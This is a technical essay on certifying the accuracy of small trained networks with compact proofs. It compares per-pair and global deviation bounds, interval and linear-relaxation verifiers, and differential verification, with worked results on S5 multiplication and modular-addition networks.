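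The bias error can be large on its own. Wu and colleagues built one verifier from an earlier explanation of these networks, and its idealised model has no bias because that explanation omits it. The trained networks have large biases, and the difference between the largest and smallest would have been part of the deviation on every pair, so the group trained separate networks without a bias to test that verifier.

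### One pair worked through

Suppose that on some pair the hidden layer of the original network has length 3 and differs from the idealised one by a list of length 0.1. Suppose also that the longest list of output-weight errors has length 0.2, the longest list of idealised output weights has length 4, and no bias differs by more than 0.05. No logit can then differ by more than

0.2 × 3 + 4 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 1.05.

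The verifier also needs the signed difference between the two models' logits for the correct answer. If the correct logit is 8.3 in the idealised model and 8.0 in the original network, this adds 0.3 to the bound of 1.05, for a total deviation of 1.35. An idealised margin of 1.5 is then enough to certify the pair, because the original network's margin must be at least 0.15. If the original logit were 8.6, the signed term would be −0.3 and the total only 0.75. A verifier that doubled the bound instead of computing this term would need a margin above 2.10, so it would reject the pair in both cases.

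### A single bound for every pair

The verifier can avoid computing any hidden layer by bounding the lengths ‖h‖ and ‖h − h̃‖ from the weights. This works because ReLU never enlarges the difference between two numbers. If both are positive, ReLU leaves their difference unchanged; if both are negative, it makes them equal; and if only one is positive, the difference shrinks to the size of that number. Therefore ‖h − h̃‖ is at most the length of the difference before the ReLU. Applying the same argument with zero as the second number shows that ‖h‖ is at most ‖l(x) + r(y)‖, where l(x) and r(y) list the numbers that the hidden units hold for x and y.

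By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

‖h‖ ≤ ‖l(x)‖ + ‖r(y)‖ and ‖h − h̃‖ ≤ ‖l(x) − l̃(x)‖ + ‖r(y) − r̃(y)‖.

Replacing each of these four lengths with its largest value over the group gives one bound for all pairs. Wu and colleagues write these maxima as norms with the subscript 1,2, which denotes the largest Euclidean length of any group element's list. Computing each maximum takes one pass over the group, so the total computation is of order m|G|.

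In the example, suppose the longest l(x) has length 3 and the longest r(y) has length 2.5, and the largest errors in l(x) and r(y) have lengths 0.08 and 0.07. The global bound is 0.2 × 5.5 + 4 × 0.15 + 0.05 = 1.75, compared with 1.05 for the single pair. To save computation, the verifier doubles 1.75 instead of computing the signed term, so it needs a margin above 3.5 on a pair where 1.35 was enough.

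| Method | Operations for S5, without constant factors | Effect of doubling the group size | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force check | 221 million | 8 times the work | None |
| Bound for each pair | 1.8 million | 4 times the work | Angles between the lists; cancellation between the errors |
| One bound for all pairs | 15,000 | 2 times the work | Also the particular pair, and which units the ReLU sets to zero |

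These counts assume ordinary matrix multiplication. An intermediate version would store the four lengths for each group element and add them up pair by pair. This takes on the order of m|G| + |G|² operations, about 30,000 for S5, and keeps pairs with small errors separate from pairs with large ones.

Lemma G.1 uses little information about the weights beyond their lengths. Gross and colleagues' programs for the transformer that finds the largest number also use other information, such as how widely the entries within each row of a matrix are spread.

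### Intervals and linear relaxation

General-purpose verification tools work without an idealised model. They typically take a box, which is a range for every input coordinate, and try to prove a property at every point inside it. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the input ranges and computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. For the lower end of a weighted sum, it uses the lower ends of inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of inputs with negative weights. For the upper end, it does the reverse. It then applies ReLU to both ends. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), the calculation takes only two forward passes through the network.

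The ranges can be far too wide. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, acknowledge that the bounds can be quite weak for general networks, so they train networks to have tight bounds. A verifier can't do this when it has to certify a network with fixed weights.

Replacing a finite set with a box can lose information before any calculation starts. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and has only two valid inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its output is 0 on both. The smallest box containing them lets x₁ and x₂ vary independently from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic then bounds each difference by [−1, 1], each ReLU by [0, 1], and their sum by [0, 2].

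Half of this range is error from the interval arithmetic. The two ReLUs can't both be positive, because their inputs have opposite signs, but interval arithmetic bounds each one separately and adds the upper bounds. Linear relaxation removes this error by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines and keeping those bounds as formulas in the inputs. When s = x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) lies between s/2 and (s + 1)/2, and ReLU(−s) lies between −s/2 and (1 − s)/2. Adding these bounds cancels s and leaves the range [0, 1].

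No method can narrow this further over the whole box, because the box contains (1, 0), where the output is 1. The valid inputs lie on the diagonal, but the box also includes points off it.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a linear relaxation method that chooses the lines separately for each unit. Its successor, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the lines to tighten the final bound and combines them with branch and bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the tool finds a linear lower bound and takes its minimum over the box. If this minimum is inconclusive, the tool splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part, where the lines fit the network more closely. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural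 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the tool added Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away regions where the tool has already ruled out a counterexample.

α,β-CROWN also won the following year's contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and for 1,982 of these it proved that the property held. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses CROWN's linear bounds but never splits a problem, proved 544. Splitting probably accounts for much of the gap, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and entered fewer benchmarks.

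The competition's safeNLP benchmark deliberately replaces finite sets with boxes. Its designers take a sentence, generate variants with the same meaning, and convert each into a list of 30 numbers. They draw the smallest box around the variants, and the tool tries to prove that a small network puts every point in the box in the same class. A proof covers all the variants and possibly other sentences, but a counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

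For group multiplication, boxes can't certify several inputs together. Suppose a box contains two pairs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), with the same product. The ranges for x and y are independent, so the box also contains (x₁, y₂), which has a different product. If the network is right on all three pairs, its answer changes within the box, so no tool can prove that the answer is constant there. The tool would have to split the box until the two pairs were in separate boxes, and checking a box around a single pair takes at least as much work as running the network on it. Bounding the deviation avoids this problem because a single bound can cover pairs with different products.

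### Tracking the difference between two networks

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) shows why using a general-purpose method to bound the original and idealised logits separately, then subtracting the ranges, gives a loose bound on the deviation. Let one network compute 2.1x and the other 2x, with x between −1 and 1. The outputs range over [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting these ranges gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The true difference is 0.1x, which lies within [−0.1, 0.1]. The subtracted range is too wide because it allows x to be 1 in one network and −1 in the other.

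Keeping the outputs as formulas in x solves the problem as long as both networks are linear. If a ReLU follows each network, the outputs still differ by at most 0.1, because they differed by at most 0.1 before the ReLUs and ReLU never enlarges a difference. A simple interval method gives a much looser bound because it has to replace the formulas with the ranges [0, 2.1] and [0, 2], whose difference is [−2, 2.1].

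ReluDiff applies this idea to two networks with the same structure and different weights. Layer by layer, it computes a range for the difference between each pair of corresponding units. At each connection, it multiplies the accumulated difference by the second network's weight, multiplies the first network's value by the difference in weights, and adds the two products. Lemma G.1 splits the error in the same way but then reduces each vector to its length, while ReluDiff keeps a separate signed range for each unit.

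Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the method on a small network whose weights they round to whole numbers. The first hidden unit computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ before its ReLU, which rounding changes to 2x₁ − 2x₂. For x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], this value ranges over [−2.9, 9.3] in the original network and [−2, 10] in the rounded one. Applying the ReLU to each range and then subtracting the original from the rounded bounds the difference by [−9.3, 10]. Tracking the difference directly gives a tighter bound. Before the ReLUs it equals 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies in [0.5, 1.1], so after them it lies in [0, 1.1].

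At the output, two layers later, separate analysis bounds the difference between the networks by [−25.76, 22.93], while ReluDiff gives [−0.53, 6.81]. Joining the networks into one that outputs their difference and analysing it with an existing tool, ReluVal, helps only slightly, giving [−21.36, 19.13]. *NeuroDiff* (2020) explains that separate analysis accumulates large errors at every unit before taking any difference, whereas ReluDiff starts taking differences in the first layer. It also notes that ReluDiff often uses plain numbers where formulas would be more precise. *SimCert* (2026) similarly argues that analysing the difference as one ordinary network ignores how close a compressed network's weights mostly stay to the originals, while tracking the two networks together lets their common part cancel.

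Two identical networks make a simple test, since their outputs never differ. Paulsen and colleagues found that ReluDiff could prove this to within any chosen tolerance in under a second, while ReluVal timed out after several hours and DeepPoly couldn't prove it however long it ran. Of 842 properties of aircraft-control, digit-recognition and activity-recognition networks, ReluDiff proved 745, and the other tools tested each proved at most 413. Lemma G.1 also proves that identical networks have equal outputs, because all its error terms are then zero.

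*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through the same test with zonotopes. A zonotope expresses every unit's value as a constant plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, the method adds a new variable for the approximation error. Two copies of a network each get their own error variable, so subtracting their zonotopes treats the errors as independent and gives [−1, 1] for the difference. A tighter approximation of the ReLU would narrow this to [−0.5, 0.5]. A third zonotope that tracks the difference from the start gives [0, 0].

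*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) compares a zonotope tool, VeryDiff, with and without tracking the difference between two networks. Tracking helped VeryDiff prove that the networks' outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other over larger input regions, but it slowed the tool down when the question was only whether both networks give the same top answer. A margin test needs a bound on the distance, so it is the kind of problem where tracking helped.

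Analyzing the two networks separately can also be competitive if the ranges are precise enough. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the effect of rounding a network's weights by propagating zonotopes through the original and rounded networks separately, and compares the results with those of a differential method. The zonotopes' advantage varied with the number of bits, and the differential method gave tighter bounds on larger input regions.

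## What the certificates showed on group-multiplication networks

Wu and colleagues computed accuracy bounds for 100 networks that they had trained to multiply in S5. Each network had 128 hidden units and was trained for 25,000 passes over the same random sample of pairs, which was 40% as large as the full set of 14,400. The networks therefore differed mainly in their random starting weights. The brute-force check gave a mean accuracy of 100%, and the experiment tested how much of that accuracy a verifier could prove in less time than brute force takes.

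### Two explanations of the same networks

Wu and colleagues compared brute force with two other verifiers, each based on a different explanation of the hidden units.

Stander and colleagues proposed one of these explanations in 2024. It links each hidden unit to a coset, which is a subgroup shifted by a fixed group element. One example is the set of 24 rearrangements that move the first object to the third place. If the true product is in the unit's coset, the unit's two numbers add up to roughly zero, so the unit has almost no effect. If the product is outside the coset, the unit can be active, and it then raises the logits of answers outside the coset relative to those inside. Together, the active units give the correct answer the highest logit.

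Wu and colleagues' own explanation uses representations, which assign each group element x a matrix ρ(x) so that multiplying elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. For one representation of S5, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space that every matrix merely permutes. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set. In their explanation, each hidden unit belongs to a pair of vectors (b, b′) from a ρ-set, and all the units for that set share one further vector, a. Up to scaling, they add the following to the logit for z:

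−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′], summed over all pairs (b, b′).

Changing x or y permutes the vectors, and since the sum covers every pair, this has the same effect as changing z. The idealised model therefore produces the same 120 logits on every input, in a different order but always with the same value on the correct answer. All 14,400 inputs have the same margin, so the verifier can find it by running the idealised model once.

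### The bounds on S5

The coset verifier gave a bound of 0% in every experiment, including those on networks without a bias. The ρ-set verifier's mean bound was 50.4%. Wu and colleagues report that it proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. With only 100 networks, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 35% to 55%.

On inspection, 55 of the 100 networks fit the ρ-set explanation, and their mean bound was 91.7%. They contributed 50.4 percentage points (55% of 91.7%) to the overall mean, so the 45 that didn't fit added almost nothing. A different 45 networks had bounds of at least 95%, and these must therefore all be among the 55 that fit. The published averages imply that the other ten that fit had a mean bound between about 54% and 77%.

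The 91.7% mean leaves out the misfits. Excluding them was likely to raise the mean, because Wu and colleagues defined misfits by studying networks with poor bounds, and the verifier itself checks some of the same properties. For a newly trained network, the overall results are a better guide, and they suggest roughly even odds of a bound near 100% or near 0%.

### A threefold speed-up

The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds on average and the brute-force check took 2.20 seconds, so the verifier was about three times as fast. The leading terms in their operation counts, m|G|² and m|G|³, differ by a factor of |G| = 120, but they leave out constant factors and smaller costs. The verifier also has to check that each proposed ρ-set is one, build the idealised weights, and compute several lengths for each pair.

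Overhead probably accounts for much of both times. A modern processor can do 221 million multiplications in well under a second, so most of the 2.20 seconds was probably spent on other work, such as moving data in memory. The leading terms matter more as the group grows, so the speed-up could be much larger on a bigger group if the explanation still holds there. S5 is the largest group for which Wu and colleagues report bounds.

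A fairer baseline is partial brute force, which runs the network on only some of the inputs. Jason Gross, an author of both the S5 paper and the earlier work on finding a maximum, described it on episode 40 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025) as the baseline for a proof that contains no understanding. In 0.75 seconds, brute force checks about 34% of the S5 pairs, so it could certify an accuracy of about 34% for every network. The ρ-set verifier does far better on most networks that fit its explanation and worse on those that don't. If we count only the leading terms instead of seconds, the same budget covers 1/120 of the pairs, and partial brute force certifies under 1%.

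The 0.75 seconds covers only checking one explanation string. Keeping the best string from several searches is sound because every string gives a true bound, but it weakens any claim about efficiency. Checking three strings takes about 2.25 seconds, which is longer than brute force, and searching for them takes more time. The threefold speed-up applies only to someone who is given the best string and checks it.

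### Why the bounds cluster near 0% and 100%

Because all the input pairs share one idealised margin, the ρ-set verifier tends to certify nearly all of them or nearly none. If the deviations on a network range from 2.0 to 2.6, for example, a margin of 3 certifies every pair, a margin of 1.8 certifies none, and only a margin within that range certifies some but not all. Wu and colleagues plot the margins and deviations for one network, on which the ρ-set verifier certifies all 14,400 pairs. The coset verifier certifies none of them, because its margins, though positive, are smaller than its deviations.

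Many of the networks with poor bounds departed from the ρ-set explanation in one of two ways.

In some networks, the vector a varied between units. The idealised model has the same margin on every input only because permuting the vectors b and b′ leaves the sum over pairs unchanged. If each pair has its own a, the permutation changes the sum, so running the model on one input no longer gives the margin for the rest. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights than the others, and Wu and colleagues suspect that their training got stuck in a poor local minimum. Their a vectors still all lay in a two-dimensional subspace.

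In other networks, some pairs (b, b′) had no hidden unit. A permutation can then move a pair with a unit onto a pair without one, so the margin again depends on the input. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum using only some of its terms, as numerical integration approximates an integral from a limited number of points.

Since the mean accuracy over all 100 networks was 100%, the networks with vacuous bounds also multiplied correctly. Their bounds were vacuous because the explanation did not describe how those networks got their answers.

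### Smaller groups

The same method gave non-vacuous bounds on two smaller groups, although the explanation fit a smaller share of the networks.

| Group | Elements | Input pairs | Hidden units | Networks that did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | 120 | 14,400 | 128 | 45% |
| S4 (rearrangements of four objects) | 24 | 576 | 64 | 48% |
| A5 (rearrangements of five objects made up of an even number of swaps) | 60 | 3,600 | 256 | 78% |

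Missing pairs were much more common on S4 and A5 than on S5. Wu and colleagues observe that pairs are missing more often in groups whose ρ-sets are large compared with the group. One ρ-set they extracted from A5 networks consists of the 12 corners of an icosahedron. It has 12 × 12 = 144 pairs, and a complete sum needs at least one hidden unit for each. They tried to reduce the number of missing pairs by giving the A5 networks more hidden units and a weaker penalty on large weights, but neither had a significant effect, so a shortage of units is probably not the whole reason.

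The description of single units was more general. Wu and colleagues found that in every group they examined, each unit's weights came from a single irreducible representation, meaning one that doesn't split into smaller representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) later supported this with a proof that each unit converges to a single irreducible representation during training. For groups whose representations need complex numbers, Wu and colleagues report only preliminary findings and no accuracy bounds.

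### From certified margins to loss

Accuracy ignores how confident a network is, so Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the cross-entropy loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the inputs. They reused the margins from the accuracy bound. Let M be the idealised margin on an input minus the bound on the deviation, so that every wrong answer's logit is at least M below the correct one. The probability of the correct answer is lowest when all |G| − 1 wrong answers are exactly M below it, which gives

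loss ≤ −log[e^M / (|G| − 1 + e^M)].

The bound on the network's loss is the average of this expression over all inputs. It holds even where M is negative and the accuracy test fails.

A margin just above zero is enough to certify the answer, but a low loss bound requires a much larger one. For S5, M = 0 gives a loss bound of log 120 ≈ 4.79, the same as the loss from assigning equal probability to all 120 answers. M = 1 gives 3.80, M = 2 gives 2.84 and M = 5 gives 0.59. Proving a loss of 0.01 requires a margin of about 9.4. The formula requires such large margins because it treats all 119 wrong answers as if their logits were equally close to the correct one, although most may be much lower. An input that fails also affects the loss bound more than it affects the accuracy bound. With M = −5, it adds 9.8 to the sum, about twice the loss from a uniform guess.

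Wu and colleagues' other approach starts from the idealised model's loss, which they can compute exactly by running that model once. Two lists of logits differ in cross-entropy by at most √2 times the Euclidean distance between them, so a bound on that distance limits how much higher the original network's loss can be. The distance combines errors over all 120 answers, so if every logit were off by 0.3, it would be about 3.3 and the loss bound would rise by 4.6, almost the loss of a uniform guess. A more refined inequality, which also uses the slope of the loss at the idealised logits, would still add at least 2.7 here.

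Neither approach gave a meaningful loss bound in the experiments. The researchers had somewhat expected this because they designed the verifiers to certify accuracy, and they think better loss bounds would probably require new techniques.

### Accuracy bounds as a test of explanations

Gross told Filan that the research began as an attempt to prove things about networks and turned into a way to measure how good an explanation is.

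I think Wu and colleagues are right to treat a tight bound as strong support for an explanation, provided that the bound takes little computation. Brute force gives a tight bound without any explanation. The verifier computes the deviation from errors in the output weights and the hidden layer, so a small deviation means that the original network resembles the idealised one internally as well as in its answers. A network that reached the same answers by a different method would usually fail. In a separate experiment on the networks that fit, Wu and colleagues replaced all the weights with their idealised versions, and the loss fell every time. This suggests that the remaining differences were mostly noise, not part of the mechanism that the explanation had missed.

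The ρ-set explanation also accounts for why networks learn some representations more often than others, a pattern the accuracy bounds did not use. S5 has two four-dimensional irreducible representations, and Chughtai and colleagues found in 2023 that networks learn one of them much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set for the common one has five vectors, so a complete sum takes 25 hidden units, while the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 units. Across all of S5's irreducible representations, the ranking by how often networks learn them matches the size of the smallest ρ-set, not the dimension.

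Causal intervention is a more common test, in which researchers change part of a network and see whether its performance changes as the explanation predicts. Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation this way on S5, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53, the group Z/53Z. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset explanation cannot hold there. The table gives mean accuracies over 128 runs for each group.

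| Change to the network | S5 | Z/53Z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of only one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 0 | 97.8% | 76.90% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |

The noise did more damage on Z/53Z, where the networks had trained for less time, but each change moved accuracy in the same direction on both groups. Some of these results would be expected under many explanations. Multiplication in S5 depends on the order of x and y, so swapping their numbers should ruin any network that has learned it. The result for the absolute value also follows from the ρ-set formula. ReLU(t) is (t + |t|)/2, and the t/2 parts cancel in the sum over pairs, so replacing ReLU(t) with |t| roughly doubles the logits. This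 makes an accurate network more confident and lowers its loss.

If the interventions had failed, that could have been strong evidence against the coset explanation. Their success was only weak evidence for it, because they also succeed where the explanation is false. With accuracy bounds, success is strong evidence for an explanation and failure is weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the two methods complementary, and add that interventions don't measure how simple an explanation is.

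The coset explanation also shows why a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. Its bound is 0% everywhere, yet its description of single units is true of all the S5 networks that Wu and colleagues examined. Any unit that follows the ρ-set explanation has the coset property, and any unit whose weights have the coset property and come from a single irreducible representation must have the ρ-set form. But the coset explanation leaves out how strongly each unit responds outside its set, how its output weights vary, and what the bias does, so the verifier must assume the worst case for each.

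Missing information about how the units combine also seems to explain the ρ-set verifier's failures. The networks that didn't fit still had both single-unit properties, but they lacked a shared *a* or a complete set of pairs. Wu and colleagues only discovered that they didn't fully understand these networks when they tried to prove bounds and failed. Researchers can therefore use a vacuous bound to find where to look, but they can't tell from it whether the explanation is false, incomplete or just hard to turn into a proof.

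*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* cites the results on groups and modular addition as showing that more detailed explanations give better bounds. The S5 results support this, but the comparison wasn't neutral, because Wu and colleagues wrote the verifiers for both their own explanation and its rival. Someone else might have found a way to get a tighter bound from the cosets.

*Evaluating Explanations* uses the dispute over these networks as its opening example of why the field needs a way to choose between explanations. It describes the two earlier accounts, one by Chughtai and colleagues and the other by Stander and colleagues, as mutually inconsistent. The algorithms they propose are inconsistent, but their observations about single units are compatible. The paper rates four interpretability methods against a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. It calls compact proofs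 promising because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity, and because an explanation generally has to describe the network's mechanism to give a non-vacuous bound. It rates compact proofs as moderate at appealing to general laws about neural networks, and the other three methods as poor. These ratings are judgements made with a rubric, and they aren't independent of the S5 work, since Louis Jaburi co-wrote both papers.

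*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) also divides the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity, which roughly correspond to tightness and compactness. The S5 verifiers measure both for one network at a time, and only after a person has worked out how to turn the explanation into a proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies this manual step as the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models.

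## Modular addition, where the idealised model is an integral

The whole numbers from 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59, in which 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11. Networks trained on this task turn numbers into angles, and their natural idealised model is an integral rather than another finite network. In *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) found that the hidden neurons act as sample points of that integral and together approximate its value. The exact integral gives the idealised logits, and the deviation is the error from summing a finite number of samples. A longer paper by Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), *Modular addition without black-boxes*, gives a fuller account and measures the error.

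### The network and its phases

The network is a small transformer with constant attention, so it averages its representations of the two inputs, a and b. A hidden layer of 512 neurons applies ReLU to the result, and a linear map produces 59 logits. Yip and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs, and it reached 100% accuracy on the full set.

Each neuron has a frequency k, a whole number, and responds to the angles x = 2πka/59 and y = 2πkb/59. For most neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the neuron's input. The main network that they study uses four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. Up to scaling, neuron i adds the following to the logit for answer c, where z = 2πkc/59:

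wᵢ · cos(z + 2φᵢ) · ReLU[cos(x + φᵢ) + cos(y + φᵢ)].

The weight wᵢ is positive, and the phase φᵢ differs from neuron to neuron. Each neuron's output phase is almost exactly double its input phase. For frequency 12, the phases are spread around the whole circle, but the gaps between them vary a lot, with a mean of 0.054 radians and a standard deviation of 0.049. Summing over the neurons of one frequency therefore approximates an integral over φ from −π to π.

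Researchers already knew about the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong and colleagues, described the resulting logits and named this method the "pizza" algorithm. But Zhong and colleagues established what the hidden layer does by running it on every input, a brute-force check that saves no computation.

### Deriving the integral

The sum of two cosines is a product:

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) = 2 cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2 + φ).

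Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, the integral splits into a linear half and an absolute half. The linear half multiplies a wave that goes round once by cos(z + 2φ), which goes round twice, and such a product integrates to zero over the full circle. In the absolute half, the 2 cancels the ½, and |cos((x − y)/2)| doesn't depend on φ, so it comes out of the integral. Substituting θ = (x + y)/2 + φ leaves

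∫ |cos θ| · cos(2θ − (x + y − z)) dθ.

Expanding the second cosine gives cos 2θ · cos(x + y − z) + sin 2θ · sin(x + y − z). The sine term integrates to zero because |cos θ| is symmetric about θ = 0 and sin 2θ is antisymmetric. The integral of |cos θ| · cos 2θ over the circle is 4/3, so

∫ cos(z + 2φ) · ReLU[cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ)] dφ = (4/3) · |cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z).

Setting x = y = z = 0 is a quick check. The left side becomes twice the integral of cos φ · cos 2φ from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

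Wu and colleagues give 2/3 for the same integral because of a stray factor of ½ in their middle line. Yip and colleagues also give 2/3, but correctly, because their ReLU acts on one cosine instead of the sum of two. The constant doesn't change which answer has the highest logit, but it does matter in a margin test. Using 2/3 for the margin and the correct scale for the deviation would make the margin look half as large as it is.

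### The margin for one frequency

The idealised logit is highest when cos(x + y − z) = 1, which happens only at the correct answer because 59 is prime. The closest wrong answers are one step of 2π/59 away in angle, so the margin is

(4/3) · |cos((x − y)/2)| · (1 − cos(2π/59)).

The last factor is only 0.0057, so even when a = b and the middle factor is 1, the margin is 0.0076, compared with a correct logit of 1.33. At frequency 12, the rivals closest in angle to the correct answer are 5 above and 5 below it rather than adjacent to it, because 12 × 5 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59.

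The margin shrinks further when x and y are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The two cosines then almost cancel for every φ, so all the neurons of that frequency have outputs close to zero. At frequency 12 this happens when a and b differ by 27, which makes the middle factor 0.027 and the margin 0.0002. Wu and colleagues call this factor the "Achilles' heel" of the method and say it forces the network to use several frequencies.

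### Why several frequencies help

Other frequencies have different rivals and different weak pairs. The closest rivals are 5 away from the correct answer at frequency 12, 23 away at frequency 18, 14 away at 21 and 8 away at 22. If the four frequencies have equal weight and a = b, the closest rival overall is 19 away, and the margin is 2.82, about 370 times the margin with a single frequency.

For a pair that differs by 27, the factors |cos((x − y)/2)| at the four frequencies are 0.03, 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98. Frequency 12 adds almost nothing, but the others still give a combined margin of 0.58. *The Clock and the Pizza* describes this combination as a form of error correction. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the spread of frequencies and phases as a majority vote that cancels the noise of single neurons. The number of frequencies can stay small as the modulus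 n grows. McCracken et al. (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, predict that on the order of log n features are enough in networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer, and confirm this in experiments.

Yip and colleagues found a second remedy in the trained weights. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, with a phase of about 2φᵢ + π. In the integral, this adds a small multiple of −cos(x − y) · cos(x + y − z) to the logit. When |cos((x − y)/2)| is near zero, cos(x − y) is near −1, so the extra term raises the correct answer's logit where the main term contributes little.

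The effect is large enough to change the overall pattern of the logits. The pizza formula explains 86% of their variance, but it explains 98% without the factor |cos((x − y)/2)|. For the absolute-value half of ReLU alone, the formula explains 99% with the factor and 85% without it. The integral therefore describes the absolute-value half very well, and the doubled frequencies act through the linear half.

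A network can also avoid the weak pairs by using separate phases for a and b and adding them in the output. The forum post *Interpreting modular addition in MLPs* proposes this form for feed-forward networks. Integrating over both phases turns |cos((x − y)/2)| into a constant, so every pair has the same margin, as in the idealised model for S5. But the neurons must then sample a two-dimensional set of phase pairs instead of a single circle.

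### The error of an uneven sum

With infinitely many well-spread neurons, the sum equals the integral. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from cosine waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer's width goes to infinity. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar limit for random, independent phases. Certifying a particular trained network requires a bound that holds for its own phases and weights, however uneven they are.

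To get one, sort the neurons of one frequency by phase and scale their weights to add up to 2π. Then lay boxes side by side from −π to π, one for each neuron, with width wᵢ and height h(φᵢ), where h is the function being integrated. The total area of the boxes is the network's sum. If h never has a slope steeper than L, then h(φ) differs from h(φᵢ) by at most L times the distance between φ and φᵢ. Let eᵢ be the distance from the phase to the middle of its box. Integrating over the box shows that neuron i contributes an error of at most

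- L(wᵢ²/4 + eᵢ²) if the phase lies inside its box,
- L·wᵢ·eᵢ if it lies outside.

Yip and colleagues use an equivalent formula but print its two cases the wrong way round. They apply it mainly to the absolute-value half of ReLU, for which L = 2, and apply it to the whole function in an appendix. The linear half is the sum of a term in a and a term in b, so it can be stored in a table. The bound doesn't include the factor |cos((x − y)/2)| because it scales the integral and its error equally.

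For n neurons with equal weights and phases in the middle of their boxes, the bound is 2π²/n. With eight neurons this is 2.47, which is useless because the integral never exceeds 1.33. If the eight phases are alternately 10° above and 10° below the middle, the bound rises to 2.95. At x = y = z = 0, the true error is 0.13 for the evenly spaced phases and 0.93 for the uneven ones, so the bound is far above the true error in both cases, but uneven spacing does make the error much larger.

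With 128 evenly spaced neurons, a quarter of the hidden layer, the bound falls to 0.15, which is still about 20 times the best margin of a single frequency. The doubled test requires the margin to exceed twice the absolute deviation, so certifying answers from one frequency with it would take more than 5,200 evenly spaced neurons.

### The measured bounds

A mean gap of 0.054 corresponds to about 116 neurons at frequency 12. If they were evenly spaced, the integration bound would be 0.17, but for the actual phases and weights it is 0.59. The absolute half repeats every half-turn, so Yip and colleagues merge the two halves of the circle and use narrower boxes, which reduces the bound to about 0.46. They then add 0.14 because the output phases aren't exactly double the input phases.

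The table gives the resulting totals for the main network. Each relative figure is the total divided by 0.85, the average absolute value of the integral. Replacing the integral with zero would give a relative error of 1, so Yip and colleagues call any bound below 1 non-vacuous.

| Frequency | Proved bound on the absolute error | Proved bound, relative | Actual error by brute force, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
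| 12 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 21 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 22 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The proved bounds are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. Much of the gap comes from cancellation, since an area with too many neurons is often next to one with too few. Yip and colleagues say they don't know how to compute this cancellation efficiently.

They also trained 150 more networks with different random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. These 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, and for 295 of them the actual errors were all below 0.1. The median integration bound for the 295 was 0.40 before dividing by 0.85, and nearly all of the bounds were below 0.85. Like the figures for the S5 networks that fit their explanation, these figures leave out the cases where the explanation fits worst.

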